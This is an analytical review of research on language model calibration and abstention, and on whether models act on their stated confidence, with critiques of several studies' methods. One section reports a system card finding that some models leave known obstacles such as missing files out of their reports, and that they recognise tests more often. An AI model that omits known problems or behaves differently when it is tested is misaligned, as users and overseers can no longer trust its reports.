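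### Invented data

Next, Aggarwal tested whether the data had to be true. The same asset's figures from another date replaced the real ones, and the invented panel was internally consistent, so a model had no way to detect the change. Twelve models each saw 24 cases in four versions:

- With a small panel of real data, they committed 24.5% of the time.
- With a full panel of real data, they committed 37.6% of the time.
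- With false indicators but a real price and market label, they committed 38.3% of the time.
- With everything false except the asset's name, they committed 36.8% of the time.

The method section shows that the prompts for the 24.5% baseline included the price, its weekly change, the momentum score and trading volume, although the abstract describes this baseline as having no real or invented data and the paper elsewhere calls it "no panel". The 12-point rise with a wholly invented panel therefore measures the effect of showing a larger panel. Going from no data to a full invented panel could have a greater effect.

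The difference between the wholly invented and real panels was −0.8 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −4.5 to +2.7. This interval is within the 5-point margin that Aggarwal treats as equivalent. The main text says this margin was set in advance, but an appendix says it was chosen after the estimate was known. Even without the margin, the interval rules out a large difference in the average.

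The experiment can't quite establish Aggarwal's conclusion that models respond to the authority of the display and not to the information in it. The invented figures were real figures from other dates, so they probably contained each kind of reading about as often as the true panels did. A model that commits only when the momentum score is below 35 would therefore commit about equally often with real and invented panels, even though its decisions depended on the numbers. The result does show that an agent with a faulty data feed may act just as readily as one with correct data, provided the false figures look plausible.

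Individual models also differed widely from the average. Claude Sonnet 5 committed 4.2% of the time with the small panel, 62.5% with the full real panel and 70.8% when the indicators were false. The corresponding rates were 0%, 45.8% and 50.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0%, 12.5% and 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. These three models account for about 10 of the 13 points that the full real panel added to the average. Both OpenAI models and Google's Gemma committed almost every time with any panel. Four models never committed, but one of them, Qwen3.7-plus, mostly produced output that the scoring software could not read, which counted as not committing.

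Even these differences depend on the questions, so a model that avoids committing on one set of unpredictable questions may commit on another. With the fullest panels for cryptocurrency, sports and weather, Opus 4.8 committed 86.1% of the time and Haiku 4.5 never did. DeepSeek V3.2, which never committed in the experiment with invented data, did so on 19.4% of these questions.

### Locating the fault

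Since the models could read the panels, Aggarwal checked whether the extra data had changed their beliefs. Their stated probabilities were on average 4.7 points away from 50% with the bare question and 7.7 points away with the full panel, while commitment rose by 48 points. This suggests the models' willingness to answer changed much more than their beliefs.

This comparison is flawed because the prompt required a probability only if the model answered, so the first average rests on about 31 answers and the second on 257. When a model declined the bare question and then answered with the full panel, there was no earlier probability to compare. Asking for a probability in every case, in a separate conversation, would show whether the model's estimate had changed.

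In another test, models first classified whether the question could be known, then chose what to do. With the full panel, they called it unknowable 90% of the time. Across bare questions and full panels, they committed on 4 of the 910 cases they had called unknowable (0.4%), and with the full panel alone, they committed on 0.9% of such cases. Overall commitment with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%, and almost all the remaining commitments came from cases that models had not called unknowable. A similarly long instruction to be thorough and diligent only reduced commitment to 47.6%, so the extra text alone does not explain the improvement.

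Aggarwal infers that models can already recognize an unpredictable question but don't use this judgment when deciding whether to answer. Alternatively, the instruction to decide whether something can be known may have given them the idea. In pilot runs, adding an "UNKNOWABLE" option or the words "50 = coin flip" made the effect disappear, and Aggarwal left these out of the main prompt because they supplied the safe answer. The instruction may give much the same hint. It works as a practical remedy under either explanation, and it had no measurable downside on answerable questions.

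Better evidence for the first explanation comes from six open-weight models that reported how much predictive edge they thought they had. Their reported edge separated answerable from unpredictable questions with an AUROC of 0.887. Applying the best cutoff to it would have sorted 83.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.9% for the models' own choices to answer or decline. The models' score rises to 73.9% if searches are excluded rather than counted as mistakes. When the models committed to an answer, they reported almost no edge 89% of the time.

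### Whether answering was a poor decision

A commitment can be very tentative. With the full panel, only 7.5% of decisions, or about one in seven of those counted as commitments, came with a probability at least 15 points from 50%. A client who hears "55%" learns little more than one who hears that the outcome is unpredictable. The prompt also described the answer option as giving the "best directional probabilistic call", which arguably covers an honest estimate near 50%.

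The experiment shows that a panel makes some models much more willing to answer. The prompt set no penalty for a wrong call or for declining, so there is no decision threshold and no way to calculate regret. How poor the choice to answer is depends on what the client does next. Declining may be much better if the client will put savings into the asset based on a 55% estimate, but answering may do no harm if the client wants a number for a spreadsheet.

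In this sample, the models' answers were less accurate than saying "50%" every time (Brier score 0.281 versus 0.250). When models gave a 55–65% chance of a rise, the price rose in 35.3% of cases, and when they gave 35–45%, it rose in 66.7%. The AUROC was 0.346, so betting against the models would have worked better than following them.

That can't be a dependable pattern if the prices were unpredictable. The models tended to follow recent trends and agreed with one another 90% of the time, so their 257 answers amount to no more than 40 separate bets. Trends probably reversed unusually often in the period these cases came from, and the same approach might have looked skillful in another period.

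A routine calibration check could easily have missed the problem, because the average stated probability (49.1%) was close to the share of cases in which prices rose (50.6%). The expected calibration error was 0.079 with five groups but 0.211 with ten, so a tester could have reported either a small error or a large one.

### Checking against trivial strategies

If every question in a test is unpredictable, a program that declines everything gets full marks. Aggarwal therefore uses Youden's J, the percentage of unpredictable questions that a model declines minus the percentage of answerable questions it declines. A program that always declines scores 0 (100 − 100), as does one that always answers (0 − 0). On the cryptocurrency, sports and weather questions with the fullest panels, both OpenAI models scored 0, Opus 4.8 scored 12 and xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 88.

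This measure also has a loophole. Every unpredictable question in these three sets contained the word "will", and none of the answerable ones did, so a program that declined whenever it found that word would score a perfect 100 without judging whether a question could be answered. The loophole cannot explain why large models commit to an answer too often, but it could greatly inflate the score of a model that has learned to decline.

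A similar check ruled out another measure, the percentage of right actions minus the percentage of wrong ones. Before running the training experiment, Aggarwal set a target score of 42. The test had 216 unpredictable questions and 72 answerable ones, so a model that always declined would be right 75% of the time and wrong 25% of the time. It would score 50, so a model could have beaten the target without learning to tell the two kinds of question apart. Accuracy needs the same check, because the correct answer was "no" for 29 of the 40 answerable stock questions, and always saying "no" would be right 72.5% of the time.

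### Training a small model to decline

Aggarwal then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, to decline unpredictable questions. The training used supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired response. The 540 synthetic training cases mostly involved dice, coins, jars and timers, and the example responses included written reasoning. Half the unpredictable cases came with a panel of irrelevant indicators. Each of these had a matching case in which the panel determined the answer, so the model could not succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel.

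The small trained model committed on none of the 40 original stock cases, however much data it saw, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval extends to 8.8%. The 54.0% commitment rate came from the 12 large models, so comparing the two rates doesn't show how much training changed the small model. When it saw two prices, the small model called the search tool in 27 of the 40 cases instead of declining, though no search could reveal a future price. A second round of training, on pairs of better and worse responses, reduced these searches to one case.

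With prompts that let the model reason, six training runs had a Youden's J between 62 and 100 on the cryptocurrency, sports and weather questions. To check whether the model had merely learned the shortcut of declining questions about the future, Aggarwal built another test of 240 questions. Some were about the future but answerable, such as whether a 25-minute timer will go off before the hour. Others were about the present but unanswerable, such as what number is showing on a covered die. The model declined all 54 unanswerable questions about the present and none of the 48 answerable questions about the future, the opposite of what the shortcut would produce.

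This test does not rule out every shortcut. Most of the 54 unanswerable questions concerned facts that already existed but were out of sight, and only 15 had truly unpredictable answers. Many of the 54 also contained words such as "fair", "hidden" or "covered", which the model might have learned to recognize. But the financial panels contained no such words, and the model declined those questions too.

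The training worked much less well when the prompt asked only for a decision and a probability. The model had learned from examples with written reasoning, but it wrote none in its 288 responses to this prompt. Reasoning written before a decision can influence that decision, because a model can draw on what it has already written. Across 11 trained versions, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 88.9–98.6% to 46.3–77.8%.

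On the unpredictable questions, most versions called the search tool instead of declining. The seven versions trained on all 540 cases committed on at most 16.7% of the questions in any domain. A variant trained without the 24 sports cases was less stable. One of its four training runs committed on all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions with the fullest panels, and it was much more confident than the large models, with probabilities an average of 18.5 points from 50%.

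Aggarwal concludes that the repair holds exactly when the format leaves room to reason. The results on the stock cases fit this explanation poorly. The prompt for those cases asked for the decision, then the probability, then one sentence of reasoning. The reasoning came too late to affect the decision, yet the model never committed. Something else about the prompts or the questions may explain part of the failure. A cleaner experiment would keep the questions and options the same and change only whether the model could reason before deciding.

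The repair also made the model overconfident. With the restrictive prompt, its stated confidence on answerable questions averaged 84.0%, but it got only 57.2% of them right. Its training examples contained only two probabilities, 90% for "yes" and 10% for "no", so none showed moderate confidence.

### Obstacles left out of a report

An agent may also discover that something is missing and not tell the user. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as summarized by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A missing file would be one such obstacle.

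Suppose an agent must add up a year's sales from 12 monthly files but can find only 11. If it reports the sum of those 11 as the annual total, its arithmetic is correct, but a manager relying on that figure may cut a budget unnecessarily. Better calibration would not necessarily prevent this, because the agent could have low confidence in the total and still not mention it in the report.

The system card covers this behavior under "Blocker Deception", so OpenAI evidently sees it as more than a gap in the model's knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. If that affects how candidly it reports problems, its omission rate may differ between tests and ordinary use.

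## Answering regardless of the penalty for error

If a prompt sets no penalty for a wrong answer, we can't determine how confident the model should be before it answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces RiskEval, a test that states the penalty. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns 0. The model should therefore answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), the usual decision threshold for these scores.

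If λ = 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 90.9%. At 80% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points, so the model should abstain even though its answer is probably right. The threshold rises from 50% at λ = 1 to 99% at λ = 100, so a model that follows the rule should abstain much more often as the penalty grows.

### Ten models, penalties from 0 to 100

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2025, many of them smaller versions such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The questions came from three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions; GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science; and GSM8K, which covers school arithmetic. The researchers gave the models the scoring rule and asked for a confidence figure with each answer, but did not mention the threshold, so the models had to work it out.

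The models abstained barely more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0 to 100. Their stated confidence also barely changed, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right. The mistake is therefore in how they decide whether to answer.

The researchers measured it in two ways. Policy consistency is the percentage of questions on which the model's choice follows the threshold rule, given its stated confidence. Normalized regret is the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold when the choice breaks the rule, and 0 when it doesn't. In the example above, answering has a normalized regret of 0.909 − 0.8 = 0.109, which is the expected loss of 1.2 points divided by 1 + λ.

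They also divided models' actual scores by 1 + λ so that results under different penalties could be compared. On this scale, where t is the threshold, a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and abstaining still earns 0. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same scale from the start. The table shows averages on HLE for penalties of 10 and above.

| | Stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Normalized utility, model's own choices | Normalized utility, threshold rule applied from outside |
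|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8% | 40.3% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.0% | 25.6% | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 50.6% | 19.2% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7% | 14.8% | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76.1% | 11.9% | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 93.5% | 49.2% | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

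Regret in this table is calculated as if each model's stated confidence were accurate, so an overconfident model can have low regret and still lose heavily. Qwen3-Next did so, with the lowest regret of all ten models. A model that is 99% confident in everything has no regret at λ = 10, however often it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues' claim that models almost never abstain seems too strong for GPT-5-mini. If a model answers every question, its normalized utility equals its accuracy minus the threshold. GPT-5-mini's normalized utility of −0.537 would then require an accuracy of around 40%, but its average confidence of 67% and expected calibration error of 0.58 suggest a much lower accuracy. It probably declined a fair number of questions, without declining many more as the penalty rose.

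The prompt's request for a "best answer" may also have encouraged models to answer. A second version included instructions to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if they weren't confident enough. The new wording made almost no difference, so unclear instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Applying the threshold from outside

To fix this, the researchers stopped letting the model decide whether to answer. They compared its stated confidence with λ/(1 + λ) and counted the question as an abstention whenever the confidence was lower. This raised GPT-5-mini's normalized utility on HLE from −0.537 to −0.087 and helped the other nine models too.

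However, a program that always abstains would have scored 0, which is higher than every repaired score in the high-penalty HLE test. The rule can't work properly if the model's confidence is too high. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 95% confidence and only four are right. At λ = 10 the rule accepts all ten, and the model scores −56. GPT-5-nano came closest to 0 mainly because its confidence was low enough for the rule to reject nearly all its answers.

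The results on GPQA are better evidence that models fail to act on their own confidence. At penalties of 10 and above, GPT-5-mini's confidence was fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.089, but its choices matched that confidence on only 16% of questions. Its normalized utility was −0.181, which the outside rule raised to 0.007. Two other models also scored just above 0 with the rule, so even with decent calibration it mostly prevented losses at these penalties.

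On GSM8K, nine of the ten repaired scores were positive, but the rule lowered GPT-5-nano's score slightly, from 0.005 to 0.002. That model's confidence averaged 81% on problems it nearly always solved, so the rule discarded correct answers.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because developers test them in a way that rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so it beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring the point.

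If two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and can guess one in ten of the rest correctly, the model that admits ignorance scores 60 and the one that guesses scores 64. The guessing model ranks higher despite making 36 false statements. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, may still score such a reply below a fair answer that contains invented facts. HLE and GPQA were among the nine, so RiskEval asked models to abstain on the kind of question where abstaining normally earns no credit.

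The scoring argument explains why false answers persist, but Kalai and colleagues also show that errors arise in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the resulting model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say it doesn't know, but accuracy scores discourage this.

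The 2025 paper argues from incentives and does not compare the same model trained under two scoring rules. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compares successive training stages of four open models and provides some evidence that later training inflates confidence. Training on preferred responses raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9 points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. But this training rewards responses that people or other models prefer, so the result doesn't show that accuracy scoring is the cause.

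Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in the prompt and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90% (the paper misprints the 3 as a 2). Stating the penalty lets one model adapt and do best at every threshold, whereas under a hidden penalty a bold model scores best when the penalty is low and a cautious one when it is high. Kalai and colleagues want this scoring in mainstream tests such as SWE-bench because a few separate tests of false answers would have little influence alongside the many that reward guessing. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error causes in practice, which varies too much between users to put in a general benchmark.

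### Stating the threshold is not enough

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, tests the idea. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t, the threshold, for abstaining, which leaves the best choice unchanged. According to Moon's summary, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they all scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

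That is a better response than Wang and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and different prompts. The *Nature* prompt gives the threshold, whereas in RiskEval the model has to derive it from the penalty.

Moon tested the *Nature* wording on 12 versions of smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one comparison, an extra line limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average percentage of 500 short factual questions on which the models abstained.

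| | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect on the abstention rate, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% did not increase the rate under either wording. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model follows the stated rule. How the prompt offers the option to abstain may also partly explain a low rate.

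If a model's beliefs stay fixed, it should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, some models did this often, and in the worst case their decisions were inconsistent on 40% of questions. Moon points out that stating a threshold might change the model's beliefs, so some of these inconsistencies may not be bad choices.

Moon then gave the models the missing probability. Each prompt included a candidate answer and the chance that it was correct, and the model had to either give that answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average score was 0.037. It rose to 0.182 when the prompt described a quiz without including an actual question. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, scored 0.46 on the version with real questions, but raising the threshold changed how often it abstained on its own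 answers by only 3.4 points.

Larger models do use confidence to some extent when deciding whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence predicts abstention on multiple-choice questions after accounting for their difficulty. Moon reports that it does, but also that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if it was more than 10% confident. A model can therefore be more willing to answer when it is more confident and still use the wrong cutoff.

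Moon also improved on the outside rule by first correcting the models' confidence. The models judged whether their own answers were true, and Moon used questions with known answers to convert those judgments into realistic probabilities. Applying the threshold to these probabilities beat constant abstention by 0.092 points per question at a threshold of 50% and by 0.012 at 75%, but there was almost no advantage at 90%.

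The correction depended on being fitted to similar questions. When Moon fitted it on trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, a different set of factual questions, the outside rule scored worse than always abstaining at the 75% threshold. An operator who fits the correction on easy questions may therefore let through too many wrong answers to hard ones.

### Separating the skills

To choose well under a stated penalty, a model must find an answer, estimate the chance that it is right and work out whether answering is worth the risk. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tests the third skill separately. Models played a game with four boxes, one of which held a prize, and could open a box or refuse. The chance of success was plainly 25%, so the models needed no knowledge and did not have to judge their confidence. The models also received four-option GPQA questions under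 the same scoring rules. The table gives their refusal rates.

| Points for right / wrong | GPQA: GPT-4o | GPQA: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPQA: Gemini 1.5 Pro | Boxes: GPT-4o | Boxes: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Boxes: Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | 7% | 42% | 6% | 99% | 93% | 98% |
| 1 / −8 | 6% | 22% | 5% | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| 1 / −4 | 4% | 16% | 4% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| 4 / −1 | 4% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 2% | 8% |

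In the first row, a correct answer earns nothing and a wrong one costs a point, so answering can never help. GPT-4o still answered 93% of the GPQA questions. At 1 / −8 the threshold is 89%, and GPT-4o refused only 6% of questions although it got just over half right when it had to answer them all. (Its accuracy follows from its score without the option to refuse.)

In the box game, the models almost always refused when the expected value was negative and usually played when it was positive, so they could evidently do the arithmetic. The researchers read 100 responses from each setting and found expected-value calculations in 95 of the box game responses but only 4 of the GPQA responses.

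Models that didn't calculate the expected score could also be too cautious. In one case, a correct answer earned 1 point and an error lost 8. The model was 95% confident but refused to answer because the penalty looked large. Answering would have earned 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average.

Splitting the task into three separate calls, one each for the answer, the confidence and the decision, raised the average GPQA score of six models at 1 / −8 from −3.47 to −1.31 points per question. GPT-4o's score rose from −3.21 to −0.05. Putting all three steps in one prompt raised the average only to −3.43. This fits the failure of Wang and colleagues' extra instruction, which also asked for everything in one response.

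All six models still scored below 0 on GPQA, so refusing every question would again have scored higher. On MMLU, an easier test of general knowledge, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored above 0.3 with separate calls. Splitting the task helps a model act on its confidence, but the gain is limited if the confidence is wrong.

These gains seem to conflict with Moon's results, where models did badly even when the prompt supplied the probability. Either of two differences could explain the contrast. Moon's prompt allowed only a single-letter answer, whereas the third call here let the model reason before choosing, and Moon's main models were much smaller.

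### Scoring confidence across levels of risk

BAS, the measure from Wu and colleagues that the first section introduced, leaves out the model's own decision to answer. It averages the points that users with every possible threshold t would earn by applying the threshold rule to the model's stated confidence s. A wrong answer again costs t/(1 − t), and only users whose threshold is at most s accept the answer, so its score is:

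- correct: ∫₀ˢ 1 dt = s
- wrong: −∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and BAS is the average over all answers. The maximum score is 1, and a model that states zero confidence in everything scores 0.

If a model gets six of ten questions right and states the same confidence s every time, its BAS is s + 0.4 × ln(1 − s).

| Stated confidence | BAS |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.157 |
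| 60% | 0.233 |
| 90% | −0.021 |
| 99% | −0.852 |

The model scores best by stating its true 60% chance of being right. If the true chance is p and the model states s, its expected score is s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s). This peaks at s = p, where the slope, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), is zero. Understating by 30 points lowers the expected score of the model in the table by 0.08, while overstating by 30 lowers it by 0.25 and leaves users worse off than if they had ignored the model.

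All 12 models that Wu and colleagues measured scored below 0 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and above 0 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The SimpleQA scores ranged from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini. Much of the gap between the two tests comes from accuracy, which for GPT-4o was 21% on SimpleQA and 91% on MedQA. But on competition mathematics, the smallest Mistral model scored higher than GPT-4o (−1.68 compared with −5.06) despite solving fewer problems (5.0% compared with 11.7%), because it was less confident in its errors.

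Very low scores also depend on the cap on confidence. The researchers set it at 99.99% because the logarithmic penalty is infinite when a model is 100% confident and wrong. Such an error then scores −8.2, but with a cap of 99% it would score −3.6. A few wrong answers at "100%" can therefore dominate a comparison between models.

The wording of the prompt's request for confidence made a large difference. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked for three candidate answers with probabilities instead of a single answer, its SimpleQA score rose from −2.97 to −0.25. Using questions with known answers to correct its original confidence figures raised the score to 0.02. For one model, 50 such questions worked about as well as 1,000.

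After this correction, all five models that Wu and colleagues tried scored between 0.00 and 0.03. The models' confidence no longer misled users, but it also gave users little reason to accept an answer to such hard questions.

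## Actions that contradict stated beliefs

When a model states 60% confidence and then answers despite a heavy penalty for errors, it may be failing to act on its belief. Or the 60% may never have been its belief, only a plausible number to write when asked for a confidence level. The two explanations need different fixes.

To measure a belief–action gap, researchers need a belief and an action that did not influence each other. A model that has just given a patient a 90% chance of kidney disease will probably recommend screening to match, and one that has just recommended screening will probably give a probability that justifies it. Agreement within one conversation is therefore weak evidence that a model acts on its beliefs, which was a limitation of Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment. Researchers usually avoid this problem by presenting the same evidence in two new conversations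 and asking for the probability in one and the choice in the other. Economists cannot do this with people, because people remember the first question.

A model may reason differently in separate conversations, which adds some noise. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A single mismatch may therefore mean only that the model reached different beliefs in the two conversations, so a good test needs many cases and preferably several answers to each.

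### Bets, searches and challenges

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared models' confidence with their behavior in three situations. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and small versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Newer models have superseded all seven, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gap between confidence and behavior is today.

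In the first experiment, models had $100 to bet on a prediction market. The right bet depends on how the model's belief compares with the market price. If "Yes" costs 25 cents and pays $1, someone who believes the chance is 50% should bet on "Yes", since each dollar buys four contracts worth $2 on average. Betting all $100 maximizes their expected money. To maximize the expected logarithm of their money, which counts large losses more heavily, they should bet the fraction (p − m)/(1 − m), where p is their probability for the side they are buying and m is its price. Here that is one third of the $100, or about $33.

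The researchers first checked that models could do this with a fair coin when the market put the chance of heads at 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the ideal bet every time, and every model except Gemma always chose the right side. They did so even though one worked example in the prompt gave the bet as $13.30 where the formula gives $40.

The main test used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. Each model bet on the side that its stated or token-based probability favored in at most 79% of cases, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side in more than half. When the goal was to maximize the logarithm of their money, most models' bets were further from the ideal bet than a bet of zero would have been. Each model still mostly chose the same side under both goals, so the bets were not random.

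The models saw the market price only when they placed the bet, and a sensible bettor might learn from it. If a model believes "Yes" is 80% likely and the price implies 45%, seeing the price might lower its belief to 60%. It should then bet less, but still on "Yes". Learning from the price therefore justifies switching sides only if the model's new belief is on the other side of the price.

Other features of the test could have inflated the mismatch. If the belief and the price are nearly equal, a small difference in the model's estimate between conversations can change which side is right, and the resulting mismatch lowers the match rate as much as a bet against a strong belief. The betting prompt also included an instruction to form an estimate first, so a model could have bet correctly on that new estimate and still contradicted the one from the other conversation. The printed prompt contains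 a single worked example, which ends in a bet on "Yes", and models may have copied it.

In the second experiment, models answered 400 trivia questions. In a separate conversation, they could call a search tool if they were unsure of the answer, and the prompt described the tool as reliably correct. Because "unsure" has no exact cutoff, Pal and colleagues tested only whether models searched less often as their confidence rose. They sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if the share of questions answered without searching rises with each step up in confidence, 0 if there is no pattern and −1 if the share falls with each step.

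Most correlations between uncertainty and searching were positive but well below 1. Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities had almost no relationship to their searches. Models also often didn't search when their confidence was close to zero, which is hard to defend when searching is free and guarantees the answer. Rank correlation can fail to detect this, because a model that searches on 3% of its least certain questions and 1% of its most certain ones may still score +1.

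The third experiment tested whether models are more likely to keep answers they are confident in when a user disagrees. After a model answered, the user told it that the answer was incorrect, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. A consistent model should do so more often when its confidence is low. The table shows the rank correlation between confidence and keeping the answer, averaged over questions about code, facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics.

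| | Confidence from token probabilities | Confidence from repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | not measured |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | not measured |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | not measured |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | not measured |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.58 |

Llama's results depend almost entirely on how the researchers measured its confidence. On the factual questions, the correlation between its confidence and its tendency to defend its answers was −0.89 using token probabilities and +0.64 using repeated sampling. By the first measure, Llama defended the answers it doubted and gave up the ones it was sure of, but by the second it behaved fairly sensibly. At least one of the measures must be a poor guide to whatever determined its behavior.

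Better-calibrated models did not reliably behave more consistently. Pal and colleagues ranked the models on both measures and found an average correlation of 0.17 across eight comparisons, which ranged from −0.46 to 0.69. Consistency correlated more strongly with task performance, at 0.51 on average. With seven models, though, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, and one of the comparisons covered only three models. The results show that a well-calibrated model can still act inconsistently, but they do not rule out a moderately strong link between calibration and consistency.

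### Testing a belief without knowing the utilities

The betting prompt stated what the model should maximize, but in a medical decision, a tester usually doesn't know how bad the model considers a missed disease, so a surprising choice might reflect unusual priorities. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Yamin and colleagues, derives two conditions that a sincere stated belief should satisfy whatever the model's utilities are.

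If a model's stated belief includes all the information it has, its action should give no further information about the truth. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. It diagnoses 40 patients as ill and clears the other 60. If the 30% includes all the information the model has, its choice of which patients to diagnose is arbitrary, and about 30% of each group should be ill. If 20 of the 40 diagnosed patients are ill but only 10 of the 60 cleared patients are, the model used information that it left out of its stated probability.

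In symbols, the condition is

a ⊥ θ | P_E,

where a is the action, θ is the truth (1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not) and P_E is the stated belief. The symbol ⊥ means that the two quantities are independent, and the vertical bar means "given". To measure a violation, the researchers predict θ from the stated belief alone, then from the belief and the action together. In the example, knowing the action reduces the mean squared error from 0.21 to 0.183, or by 13%.

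The second condition is that choices should shift in an orderly way as the stated belief rises. If the model can only diagnose or clear a patient, the chance of a diagnosis should move in only one direction as the stated probability of disease rises. A model that usually diagnoses at 20%, rarely at 50% and usually again at 80% fails this condition.

The models in this study could also defer, and the chance of deferring can reasonably rise and then fall. The general condition therefore gives each action a number, d_a = u(a,1) − u(a,0), which is how much more useful the action is when the patient is ill than when the patient is well. If q_a(p) is the probability of choosing action a at a stated belief of p, then for any two beliefs p < p′:

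Σ q_a(p) × d_a ≤ Σ q_a(p′) × d_a.

Suppose d is 0 for clearing the patient, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing. When a model states a belief of 10%, it clears 80% of patients and defers on 20%, so the weighted sum of d is 0.1. When it states a belief of 60%, it clears 20%, defers on 40% and diagnoses 40%, so the sum is 0.6 and the condition holds.

The test is lenient because nobody knows the true values of d, so a model passes if any values fit its choices. Even a model that became steadily more likely to clear patients as its stated probability of disease rose would pass, because perverse utilities could explain this behavior.

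The first condition is also weak by itself, since a model that picked both its probabilities and its actions at random would satisfy it. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, some roughly rational decision-maker who sincerely held the stated beliefs would behave the same way. This doesn't prove that the model is one, and they acknowledge that a model that misreported its beliefs skillfully enough could satisfy both conditions.

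The experiments tested GPT-5 (at minimal and high reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions of each. Two tasks used real patient data on heart disease and diabetes, and the other two used cases generated from an expert's probability models of fever and crying in children. The table shows how much knowing the action reduced the squared error of predictions, so 0 is ideal. Small negative numbers are noise.

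| | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | about 30% | 15.2% |

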